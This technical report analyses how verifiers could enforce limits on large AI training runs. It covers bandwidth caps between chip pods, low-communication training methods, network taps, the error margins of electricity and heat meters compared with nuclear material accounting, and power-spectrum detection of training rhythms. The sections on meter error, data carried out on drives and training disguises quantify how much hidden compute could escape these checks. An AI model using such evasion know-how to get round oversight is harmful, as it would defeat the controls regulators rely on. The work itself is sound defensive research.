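Scher and Thiergart propose limiting bandwidth inside the building by dividing the chips into pods of about 128, with the usual fast links (400 Gb/s or more) within each pod and very slow links between pods. Each pod then has its own boundary, and a training run that needs more than one pod has to send its updates through the slow links.

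The proposal works because pods exchange far more data in training than in inference. In data parallelism, the most common way to split up a training run, each pod holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The pods then exchange and average their calculated changes to the model, which contain one number for every parameter. During inference, a pod only receives and sends text.

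Scher and Thiergart compare the network traffic of training and inference for Llama 3.1 405B. In training, a set of parameter changes comes to about 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Meta's pods processed a batch every 6.2 seconds, so each pod had to send and receive about 131 GB per second. In inference, 16 chips can read about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for 128 chips, or 85 KB per second. The training traffic is about 1.5 million times the inference traffic.

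They then allow for training methods in which pods communicate rarely. Early results suggested to them that pods could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress each update 100-fold, which would cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB per second. They set the limit about 100 times lower than that, so that even this kind of training would be too slow to be worthwhile.

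| Traffic for one pod of 128 chips | Bytes per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training updates | 131 GB |
| Updates with rare, compressed exchanges | 13.1 MB |
| Proposed limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB |
| Text read during inference | 85 KB |
| Text written during inference | 17 KB |

Pods can also share a model by each holding some of its layers and passing intermediate results between them. At the proposed limit, a model built to suit this arrangement would process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

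#### What the limit would achieve

The limit leaves the site's total computation unchanged, but it restricts how much can go into any one model. At the example site, a pod of 128 A100s could perform at most $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations in 90 days. A run of $10^{26}$ operations would need more than 300 such pods working together. No power meter provides this kind of bound, which is arguably closer to the purpose of a rule about training runs.

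The right pod size depends on the rule being enforced and the chip being used. According to Rahman, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training from scratch above $10^{24}$ operations. A single pod of 128 H100s at peak speed would come close to that limit in 90 days without exchanging any data with other pods. To enforce that treaty, the verifier would need smaller pods, which make inference less efficient.

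#### What access it needs

The verifier needs physical access to the building, but not to the operator's code, data or models. Scher and Thiergart suggest special networking equipment with a physical switch that sets the speed to slow or fast and whose setting an inspector can see. Cameras and random inspections would check the switches and cables, and the verifier would also monitor the equipment's supply chain, in case someone had made a slow cable faster than it looked. A connection about as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run, so they also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

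Ordinary work would be impossible over the slow links alone. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, so the pod would need occasional periods of fast access, perhaps once every 48 hours. The proposal doesn't specify the details of these periods. At Llama's training pace, a pod completes about 28,000 steps in 48 hours, so pods that exchanged updates only during these periods would diverge for far longer than in any of the tests described below.

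Scher and Thiergart rate the proposal as highly feasible and think it could be ready in under two years. But they present the 1 Mb/s figure as an illustration and call their allowance for distributed training "a large source of error". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a May 2025 survey, likewise lists pod size and outside bandwidth among its open research questions.

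Some of their other doubts concern honest users. A pod that generates images or video may need more than 1 Mb/s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* also notes that chat services tend to send text in a format that favours quick delivery over compactness, so they use more than 17 bits per token today. Another doubt is that a state could flip the switches back if it decided to leave the agreement.

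A more fundamental doubt is that training can consist largely of inference, which the slow links allow. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, a program scores them, and the scores determine how to change the weights. Writing the answers is inference. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, in which the machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. If inference of this kind made up most of the compute used to train a dangerous model, the limit would restrict only a small part of that training.

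The pods writing answers would still need updated versions of the model, which are large. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that most weights barely change between exchanges, and used this to shrink the updates for a 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5 to 2.4 GB. Even the smaller update would take more than five hours to send at 1 Mb/s.

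### Training that communicates rarely

Since Scher and Thiergart wrote, several groups have trained models over slow links. Most build on DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average the accumulated changes. If the sites exchange changes every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) puts the increase in loss (a measure of the model's prediction errors) at 1% or less with up to 500 steps between exchanges.

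Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites continue when others fail or fall behind. In simulations with eight data centres, it needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2–5 Gb/s.

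The full paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), reports that cutting each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%. Cutting to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and cutting to 1 bit raised it by 83%.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) succeeded with 2 bits in *Covenant-72B*, so these failures do not mark a hard lower limit. The group trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 participants contributing at once. Each participant sent only the largest 1.6% of the changes and saved the rest to add to later updates. This shrank the updates by a factor of 146, and the chips still spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which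 Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scoring 80.6% against 84.3%. The two models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links.

Under the 1 Mb/s limit, a participant using this method would need 4.4 hours to upload one compressed update of about 2 GB, compared with the 20 minutes of computing that produced it. Each participant also had to download everyone else's updates. Scher and Thiergart started from 16-bit updates sent at every step and allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in upload. By compressing updates and exchanging them every 30 steps, the participants achieved a reduction of about 2,200-fold, well short of that allowance.

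The margin could shrink. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, reports that the method remained competitive with DiLoCo in smaller models at 250 steps between exchanges. If 250 steps also worked for a model of Llama's size with Covenant-72B's compression, network traffic would fall about 18,000-fold, and the limit would slow training by a factor of nearly 60 instead of 100.

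Researchers are still finding ways to reduce network traffic during training, at least in small experiments. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each copy of a model sends a small selection of its parameters to a few other copies, and the recipients change from round to round. In one configuration, each copy sent a sixteenth as many values as it would have by sending the whole model to two others. The method achieved lower loss than the other decentralised methods tested, but the model had only 134 million parameters.

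Scher and Thiergart assumed 100-fold compression for layer-by-layer sharing. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research has achieved up to that much while training an 8-billion-parameter model. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 1,250 tokens per second already includes this compression, so their conclusion stands.

Model quality also falls as the number of separate copies grows. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute for the same result. On the same extrapolation, 320 copies would need about three times as much. Matching an ordinary run of $10^{26}$ operations would then take about $3\times10^{26}$, more than the example site can perform in 90 days. This is a long way to extrapolate from eight copies, and other evidence is more favourable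 to the method. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which low-communication training improved with model size and sometimes outperformed ordinary training.

Model quality after fine-tuning is less certain. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare loss during initial training and few test models after fine-tuning. Covenant-72B partly fills this gap. Its fine-tuned version was broadly competitive with similar chat models, but it trailed one by 15 points on a test of school mathematics.

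### Limits outside inspected buildings

Rahman instead considers a developer who spreads a run across many small, unregistered sites. He uses a simulator based on published experiments to estimate the cheapest hardware that could perform the equivalent of a $10^{25}$-operation run within about two years.

| Connection speed of each site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $13 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $31 million |
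| 30 Mb/s | $119 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.8 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, this is about three times the cost of doing the run in one place. Small sites also have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient run of about $6.4\times10^{24}$ operations. All of these figures extrapolate well beyond the largest published run, Covenant-72B, which used about $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations.

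Rahman concludes that capping bandwidth and monitoring internet traffic are both likely to be ineffective. He objects to caps mostly because they would be hard to enforce. A fast connection costs very little compared with the chips, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. Monitoring would also be difficult, because a site in such a run could need less than 40 Mb/s, while the average US household connection uploads at 57 Mb/s.

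His cost estimates support Scher and Thiergart's proposal where inspectors can enforce it. Cutting bandwidth from 100 to 10 Mb/s multiplies the cost by 90, and their limit is ten times lower still. The two conclusions are compatible because theirs concerns pods in a building that inspectors visit, while his concerns sites that nobody has registered.

Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to limit decentralised training more than bandwidth does. It thinks training over the internet is probably feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather enough compute to catch up this decade. As of December 2025, the largest completed decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. However, Epoch's forecast is about open projects that pool spare machines, and a state that already owned the chips would not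 face the same shortage.

### Reading the traffic inside

The meters described so far only count bytes, whereas a network tap copies the data passing through a cable so that a verifier can examine it. At the building's edge, the data is mostly customers' requests and the model's replies. A tap on the internal network can capture the arrays of numbers that chips exchange during a computation, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* recommends this as an additional layer of defence.

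Baker and colleagues treat internal taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips, as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The verifier would check the captured data for discrepancies with the declared work. This is much stronger evidence than a byte count, because the data has to be consistent with a particular model and inputs. But a tap doesn't count operations, and it captures nothing from a chip that works alone on data in its own memory. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to establish from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

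Internal traffic also contains the operator's most valuable secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that the taps give the verifier only hashes of the traffic, short codes that change if the data changes. The operator keeps the full record. The verifier can later demand a random sample of it, check the sample against the hashes, and test it by re-running the computation in a secure environment that reveals only the result.

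Encryption barely changes the size of a file, so a byte counter works just as well on encrypted traffic, and a limit on bytes holds whatever the contents are. But the verifier can't tell whether the bytes were a model or a video. A tap on an encrypted internal link would record only sizes and timings, so it would lose most of its advantage over a counter. To make the tap useful, the operator would have to leave those links unencrypted or provide the keys for the sampled records.

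Neither device registers data that leaves on a hard drive. One terabyte carried out each day averages 93 Mb/s, 93 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for a pod. A verifier who relies on traffic limits therefore also has to monitor what people carry in and out. Cankaya's plan includes continuously monitoring everyone who enters or leaves and the devices they handle, and installing sensors that raise an alarm if the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sound.

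## How much could hide within the meters' errors?

A heat meter can expose an unmetered electricity supply because the heat leaving a site should match the electricity entering it. In practice the two readings never match exactly, so an unmetered supply smaller than the usual difference between them could run chips for months unnoticed.

### Random error and bias

Suppose the example site's electricity meter takes a reading every minute, and each reading is off by about 1%, or 0.5 MW, in a random direction. A 90-day window contains 129,600 readings. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the error of the average is the error of one reading divided by the square root of the number of readings, which is 360 here. The average is therefore off by about 1.4 kW, or 0.003% of the site's draw.

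Bias does not shrink this way. A meter that always reads 0.2% low is 0.1 MW low in the first minute and 0.1 MW low on average after 90 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, also recognises errors that stay constant for only part of the period. For example, if the verifier swapped the meter every 30 days for one with an unrelated bias, the three biases would partly cancel, and the typical error of the 90-day average would fall by a factor of $\sqrt3$. Calibration against a known standard can remove some bias, but some unknown bias always remains.

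Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect power meter because random noise averages out over the window. Calibration error does not average out, and they acknowledge that it would widen β, their bound on hidden compute.

### What the standards permit

Manufacturers sell electricity meters by accuracy class. IEC's *Electricity metering equipment* (2020), the international standard for the most accurate meters, defines classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The number is the permitted error as a percentage of the reading. Clipsal's *Frequently asked questions* (2021), a manufacturer's guide, says such figures apply at full load, with current and voltage in step, and accuracy is worse at lower loads. The standard also allows extra error for outside influences on the meter, listed in a separate table.

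These meters connect through transformers that scale down the site's current. According to EVS (2021), the Estonian edition of the standard, current transformers have accuracy classes of their own. Age also makes a meter's accuracy less certain. NMI (2022), Australia's measurement institute, dropped durability requirements from its rules for electricity meters because the country had no agreed durability standard.

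Heat meters are much less accurate because they combine three measurements. A flow sensor measures the water, a pair of thermometers measures its change in temperature, and a calculator multiplies the results. OIML's *Heat meters* (2002), a model regulation for national authorities, sets a limit for each part. In per cent, the limits for the calculator, the thermometers and a class 2 flow sensor are

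$$E_c=0.5+\frac{\Delta\Theta_{\min}}{\Delta\Theta},\qquad E_t=0.5+\frac{3\,\Delta\Theta_{\min}}{\Delta\Theta},\qquad E_f=2+\frac{0.02\,q_p}{q}.$$

Here $\Delta\Theta$ is the temperature difference, $\Delta\Theta_{\min}$ the smallest difference for which the meter is rated (preferably 3 °C), $q$ the flow and $q_p$ the highest flow the meter can handle continuously. With a 10 °C rise and full flow, the limits are 0.8%, 1.4% and 2.02%. The limit for the whole meter is their sum, 4.2%. With a 3 °C rise it would be 7%, because a small error in either thermometer is a large share of such a small difference.

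| Meter and class | Permitted error | At 50 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 0.1S | 0.1% | 0.05 MW |
| Electricity, 0.2S | 0.2% | 0.1 MW |
| Electricity, 0.5S | 0.5% | 0.25 MW |
| Heat, class 1 (provisional) | 3.2% | 1.6 MW |
| Heat, class 2 | 4.2% | 2.1 MW |
| Heat, class 3 | 5.3% | 2.6 MW |

The heat figures assume the same 10-degree rise and full flow. Class 1 is provisional because OIML was waiting for better flow sensors and test procedures. Where a country sets separate limits for meters in service, OIML doubles the permitted error, so a class 2 meter at the example site could be wrong by up to 4.2 MW and still comply.

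According to European guidance from CEN (2021), heat meters work correctly only if the designer has allowed for the actual range of flows and temperatures. Their accuracy classes apply to liquid in a heat-exchange circuit, so they don't cover measurements of heat that leaves in air.

### The error of the balance

The limits in the table are the worst errors the rules allow. To combine the meters' errors, the verifier needs the standard error, the typical size of an error (strictly, its root mean square). If a part's error is equally likely to fall anywhere within its limit, its standard error is the limit divided by $\sqrt3$.

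Independent errors sometimes cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their plain sum. For the class 2 heat meter, this gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.8^2+1.4^2+2.02^2}}{\sqrt3}\approx1.5\%,$$

or 0.75 MW at the example site. The flow sensor contributes about 60% of the total under the square root, so a better one would help most.

For the electricity meter, 0.1 MW is a slightly cautious standard error, since it is the class limit itself, but it leaves some room for the transformers. In steady conditions, the residual is electricity in minus heat out, and its standard error is

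$$\sigma_R=\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_H^2}=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.75^2}\approx0.757\ \text{MW}.$$

The electricity meter adds less than 1% to the heat meter's error. A perfect electricity meter would hardly improve the check.

Every other port and store adds its squared error to that of the balance. Over 90 days the stores matter little, but heat that leaves in air is a problem. Suppose a tenth of the heat leaves this way, and the verifier knows that part with a standard error of 10%, or 0.5 MW. The heat meter then covers the other 45 MW, and the standard error of the balance rises to 0.85 MW.

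### The smallest supply the check can detect

An unmetered supply makes the residual negative, so the verifier needs an alarm level below zero. If the level is close to zero, the verifier will catch small supplies but also falsely accuse many honest sites.

If the errors follow the usual bell curve, an honest site has a 5% chance of a residual more than 1.645 standard errors below zero. That puts the alarm at −1.24 MW. A hidden supply of exactly 1.24 MW would set it off only half the time, because the meters' errors are as likely to push the residual back above the alarm level as to push it further below. To be detected 95% of the time, a supply has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors:

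$$L=(1.645+1.645)\,\sigma_R=3.29\times0.757\approx2.5\ \text{MW}.$$

The next table shows how many operations each supply could power over 90 days, using the A100 figures of 2.53 pJ per operation for realistic AI work and 0.51 pJ for the operation that uses the least energy.

| Unmetered supply | Chance of an alarm | Operations at 2.53 pJ | Operations at 0.51 pJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 16% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
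| 1 MW | 37% | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 MW | 84% | 6.1 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 2.5 MW | 95% | 7.7 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 MW | 99% | 9.2 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The check would therefore almost certainly expose the 30 MW of gas engines in the earlier example, because they would put the residual about 40 standard errors from zero. A source of 2.5 MW would supply enough energy in one window for 8% to 38% of a $10^{26}$ run.

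The hidden total grows over time, because a bias that hides 2.5 MW this quarter can hide it again next quarter. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 2.5 MW could power a full $10^{26}$-operation run in about 236 days. To rule out such a run over Parshall's 740 days, the check would have to detect 0.8 MW, which requires a heat measurement with a standard error of about 0.44% instead of 1.5%.

Bias also changes the meaning of a 5% false-alarm rate. If the errors are purely random, each honest site sets off a false alarm in about one window in twenty. If they are mostly bias, about one honest site in twenty sets off the alarm in window after window until someone recalibrates its meters, while the others almost never do. Repeating the test therefore doesn't show whether an alarm is false, but installing a second heat meter might. Averaging two heat meters with unrelated biases would lower the smallest detectable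 supply from 2.5 to 1.8 MW. Two meters from the same factory, calibrated on the same test rig, might share most of their bias, in which case averaging them would help very little.

The 95% figure assumes that the operator doesn't know the meters' biases. For a certificate to hold even against an operator who does know them, the verifier has to allow for the largest errors the meters are permitted. An honest site could show a discrepancy of up to 2.2 MW (2.1 from the heat meter and 0.1 from the electricity meter), so the alarm threshold has to be set there. If the errors run the other way, a hidden supply of up to 4.4 MW would go undetected. That is enough for $1.4\times10^{25}$ operations in 90 days at the higher figure for energy per operation, or $6.7\times10^{25}$ at the lower one.

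### A 1 GW site

The meters' errors are percentages of the load, so in megawatts they grow with the site. At 1 GW, the standard errors are 2 MW for electricity and 15 MW for heat, and the smallest supply that the check detects 95% of the time is about 50 MW, as much as the entire example site draws. Over 90 days, that supply could power $1.5\times10^{26}$ operations at 2.53 pJ each or $7.6\times10^{26}$ at 0.51 pJ each. Both totals exceed the threshold for a regulated run, which stays at $10^{26}$ regardless of the site's size, so the same meters could exclude a full run in one window at the smaller site but not at this one.

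A site this large would probably have many cooling loops. With 20 loops of 50 MW, each with its own heat and electricity meters, the errors would partly cancel if the meters erred independently, and the smallest detectable supply would fall to about 11 MW. That would still be enough for $3.4\times10^{25}$ to $1.7\times10^{26}$ operations. Any bias the meters share would not cancel, so the real figure would lie between 11 and 50 MW.

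### When the meter is the weak point

Error in the electricity meter matters little for energy that passes through the meter. At the example site, the error is 0.1 MW, or 1 W per chip, in either direction. The verifier therefore has to widen the unexplained range of overhead power by 2 W per chip, from 41.2 to 43.2 W. This raises the headline β of 1.16 by less than 0.01 and the most restricted figure from 0.059 to 0.061.

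Converting energy to operations introduces far more uncertainty than the meters do. At the 42% utilisation used for the headline β, uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses leaves 143 W per chip unexplained, or about 14 MW across the site. Uncertainty about overhead adds another 4 MW. Using a class 0.1S meter instead of a 0.2S one would reduce meter error by 0.05 MW, while these two uncertainties total about 18 MW.

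The heat sensor matters much more for a supply that bypasses the electricity meter. The verifier compares the meter's reading with the declared work, and that reading doesn't include the bypassing supply, so knowing exactly how much energy the work uses doesn't help expose it. Only the heat check limits its size. Whether 2.5 MW means 8 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^25 operations still depends on the conversion from energy to operations, but halving the sensor's error would roughly halve both figures.

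The hidden supply adds to whatever the operator can hide behind the electricity meter. Adding 2.5 MW, or 25 W per chip, to the most restricted case raises β from 0.059 to about 0.090. Narrowing the range of energy that a computation might use is therefore much less useful unless the heat measurement also improves.

Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, though with extra error from all the other equipment they cover.

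### Plutonium that goes missing on paper

Nuclear inspectors have worked with balances of this kind for decades. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, and the IAEA wants to know whether any of it has gone missing. For each accounting period, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF}=(PB+X-Y)-PE,$$

where $PB$ is the measured stock at the start, $X$ what came in, $Y$ what went out and $PE$ the measured stock at the end. This is the energy balance residual with plutonium in place of energy. The sign of interest differs, since the inspectors are looking for plutonium that has left without a record and the power verifier for energy that has entered without one.

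In a nuclear facility that handles only countable items, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Counting chips resembles this case. Metering energy resembles accounting for material in a plant full of liquids and powders, where the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF because of measurement error and tests whether that error is large enough to explain the figure.

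The inspectors are trying not to miss a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, or 8 kg for plutonium. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% in a reprocessing plant's balance, a value that dates from the 1970s and was still listed in the agency's glossary in 2022.

In a large plant, a 1% measurement uncertainty amounts to far more than 8 kg of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The smallest detectable loss is again 3.29 times the standard error, for 95% detection and 5% false alarms. With one balance a year, Miller put it at 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. At 1% uncertainty, this implies a throughput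 of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year. Detecting a loss of 8 kg would require an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

By this measure, the heat check does fairly well at the 50 MW site, where the smallest supply it can detect could power less than half of one regulated run per window. At the 1 GW site, the smallest detectable supply could power 1.5 to 7.6 runs, which is closer to the situation at Rokkasho.

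The detection goals have always been flexible. An advisory group proposed numerical values in 1977, and *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. For a time the IAEA used a looser goal for large plants, based on what the instruments could detect. Lyman thinks inspectors should instead accept more false alarms, as airport security does. At the example data centre, accepting a 20% false-alarm rate would lower the smallest detectable supply from 2.5 to 1.9 MW.

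#### More frequent balances

Closing the balance more often reduces the amount of plutonium in each balance. At Rokkasho, a weekly balance would cover about 144 kg, and the smallest detectable loss would be 4.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But cleaning out the equipment and taking a full inventory takes about a week, so a plant has to estimate the material in its pipes and tanks while it keeps running.

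Frequent balances are best at catching an abrupt loss. Slow, steady losses are harder to catch because the amount lost in each period can stay within that period's error. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese citizens' group's review of the country's plutonium figures, notes that yearly MUFs below one significant quantity can add up to more than one over several years. The IAEA therefore also tracks the running total. Similarly, a weekly heat balance could catch a large supply of energy sooner, but if the error is mostly bias, a steady supply of 1 MW is no easier to detect in a week than in a year.

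#### What happens when the books don't balance

Unexplained discrepancies have lasted for years. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The instrument that measured the stuck powder had an uncertainty of about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator at first resisted cutting open the equipment. After the discrepancy became public, the operator spent $100 million to remove, clean and replace equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

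A balance can also catch what other systems miss. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first sign of trouble was an anomaly that the accounting staff noticed in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began.

#### Seals and cameras

The IAEA combines accounting with containment and surveillance, which means physical barriers, seals and cameras. Once inspectors have measured a container, a seal lets them trust the measurement later without repeating it. Cameras record when no inspector is present, and radiation detectors at doorways can register material leaving.

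These measures compensate for measurement error because they don't depend on small differences between large numbers. A detector at a door responds to the plutonium that passes it, regardless of how many tonnes the plant has processed that year. The equivalent at a data centre would be seals and cameras wherever a power cable or fuel delivery could enter. But a broken seal doesn't prove that anyone removed material, so the IAEA has to measure again to find out.

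Nuclear safeguards have also relied heavily on cooperation. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed Rokkasho's safeguards, who credited their success to "the open and full cooperation between all parties". He doubts that even a sophisticated system would work without it, and an operator hiding a training run would be unlikely to cooperate.

### Plutonium can be found again

Plutonium is very nearly conserved, so any that is missing must still exist somewhere or have turned into something else. Some decays or changes in a reactor, but at known rates, so inspectors can correct for this. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than expected, and it later attributed 29 kg of the gap to decay into americium. The fuel factory resolved most of its discrepancy by opening the equipment and recovering the powder.

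A verifier can't do the same for computation. Energy is conserved, so the balance works as it does for plutonium, but the energy behind last quarter's discrepancy has already dispersed as heat. Searching the building later can't recover that energy or establish how many operations it powered. The discrepancy might reflect $4\times10^{25}$ operations, or a bank of electric heaters and no computation.

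The IAEA does use heat to check for hidden activity at some research reactors. It measures the coolant's flow and temperature, calculates the reactor's power, and uses the result to determine whether the reactor could have made a substantial amount of undeclared nuclear material. The instruments do the same job as a data centre's heat meter, but the inference from a reactor's heat is stronger because each fission releases nearly the same amount of energy. In the A100 experiments, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 25.

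## Do faster meters, or meters nearer the chips, reveal more?

A 90-day energy total does not show when the site used the energy. Suppose the example site trains one large model, and each round has a 0.7-second burst of arithmetic at 55 MW and a 0.3-second lull at 38.5 MW while the chips exchange results. The site then averages 50 MW and uses 108 GWh over the window, the same as at a constant 50 MW. A meter that takes several readings per second can distinguish the two cases.

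### A line in the power spectrum

A power spectrum splits a varying signal into smooth waves and gives the strength of each one at its frequency, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). A regular rhythm produces a narrow peak, called a line. In the example, the wave at 1 Hz has an amplitude of

$$\frac{2\times16.5}{\pi}\,\sin(0.7\pi)\approx8.5\ \text{MW},$$

where 16.5 MW is the difference between the burst and the lull.

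The line is this strong because all the chips in the run speed up and slow down together. When the power draw of $N$ chips rises and falls in step, the site's draw swings $N$ times as much as one chip's. If the chips varied independently, their swings would partly cancel, and the total would typically swing only $\sqrt N$ times as much. For 100,000 chips, the swing is about 316 times larger when they move in step.

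In this one respect, a meter on the whole site has an advantage over a meter on a chip. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on datacentre power, measured the rhythm on a single A100, where it changed a draw of about 370 W by only a few watts. A lone chip doesn't have to wait for other chips, so it has no real lull.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run varies because each round lasts until the slowest chip has finished, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the run for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can then miss the run. In the simulations, such a test caught 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady, 59% when it typically varied by 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it varied by 0.4 Hz.

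The simulated site runs one large job that accounts for 90% of the peak power of its AI work. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The large job is either training or inference, and the verifier has to decide which from five minutes of power readings. In training, the power draw rises and falls in rounds that repeat between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. Bursts fill 55–80% of each round, and the draw drops by about 30% in the lulls.

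To follow a moving line, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. They cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculate the strength of the swings in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The tracker then picks one frequency per frame so as to maximise

$$V=\frac1M\left[\sum_{j=1}^{M}L_{k_j,\,j}-\sum_{j=2}^{M}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right].$$

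Here $M$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the position of the chosen frequency in the list of 23, and $L$ is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median in its frame. The first sum is higher for a path that stays on strong frequencies. The second subtracts one point for every step up or down the list between frames, so a slowly drifting line loses far fewer points than a path that jumps between random peaks. The verifier treats the window as training if $V$ exceeds a threshold, set so that 1% of simulated windows without a large training run exceed it.

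The tracker detected every training run when the rhythm drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested.

#### How fast the meter has to be

The tracker works only if the meter takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection falls to 33%.

Averaging matters because it flattens the swings. If each reading is the mean over $\tau$ seconds, a wave of frequency $f$ keeps only a fraction

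$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f\tau)}{\pi f\tau}\right|$$

of its amplitude. For a 1 Hz wave, half-second averaging keeps 64%, so the 8.5 MW wave in the example appears as 5.4 MW. One-second averaging removes it completely, because each reading then covers exactly one burst and one lull. In the simulations, detection was 94% with half-second averaging and 32% with one-second averaging, even when the meter took 20 readings per second.

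Two readings per second is also an optimistic minimum, because it applies only to a meter with no filter against fast variations. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole range of rhythms.

These speeds are modest, but a verifier can't assume that a site's own monitoring reaches them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta manages power at a 150 MW site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Its power-capping software takes one reading per second and averages over seven seconds. This is fast enough to protect circuit breakers, which tolerate short overloads, but the averaging would erase the training rhythm.

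### Training in disguise

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. Only two forms of a single disguise hid more than half of the windows, one hiding 55% and the other 73%.

Both forms make training less efficient, though neither slows the chips down. In tests with a language model of 30 million parameters, the first form needed 267% more compute to reach the same loss, and the second needed 93% more. Retuning the training settings reduced the second figure only to 81%. The penalty at full scale is unknown, because frontier models are thousands of times larger. If the 93% penalty also applied to them, matching an honest run of $10^{26}$ operations would take $1.9\times10^{26}$. The example site could just manage that in 90 days if it did nothing else and ran at the fastest speed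 measured on real 16-bit programs.

A run that hides in most windows still has to hide in every window, and a day contains 288 of them. To combine the windows without letting false alarms pile up, Kimpson and colleagues turn each score into a multiplier. Let $p$ be the fraction of training-free windows that score at least as high. The multiplier is

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}.$$

The alarm goes off when the running total reaches 1,000. A window that scores in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, and an average window multiplies it by about 0.7. At a site with no hidden training, the multiplier averages 1, so the total has no tendency to grow. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm at such a site is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the alarm went off three times.

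| Time watched | Runs caught, first form | Runs caught, second form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Longer observation would not catch all of the remaining 13%. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs in the second form, the total did not grow on average, so this test would never flag them.

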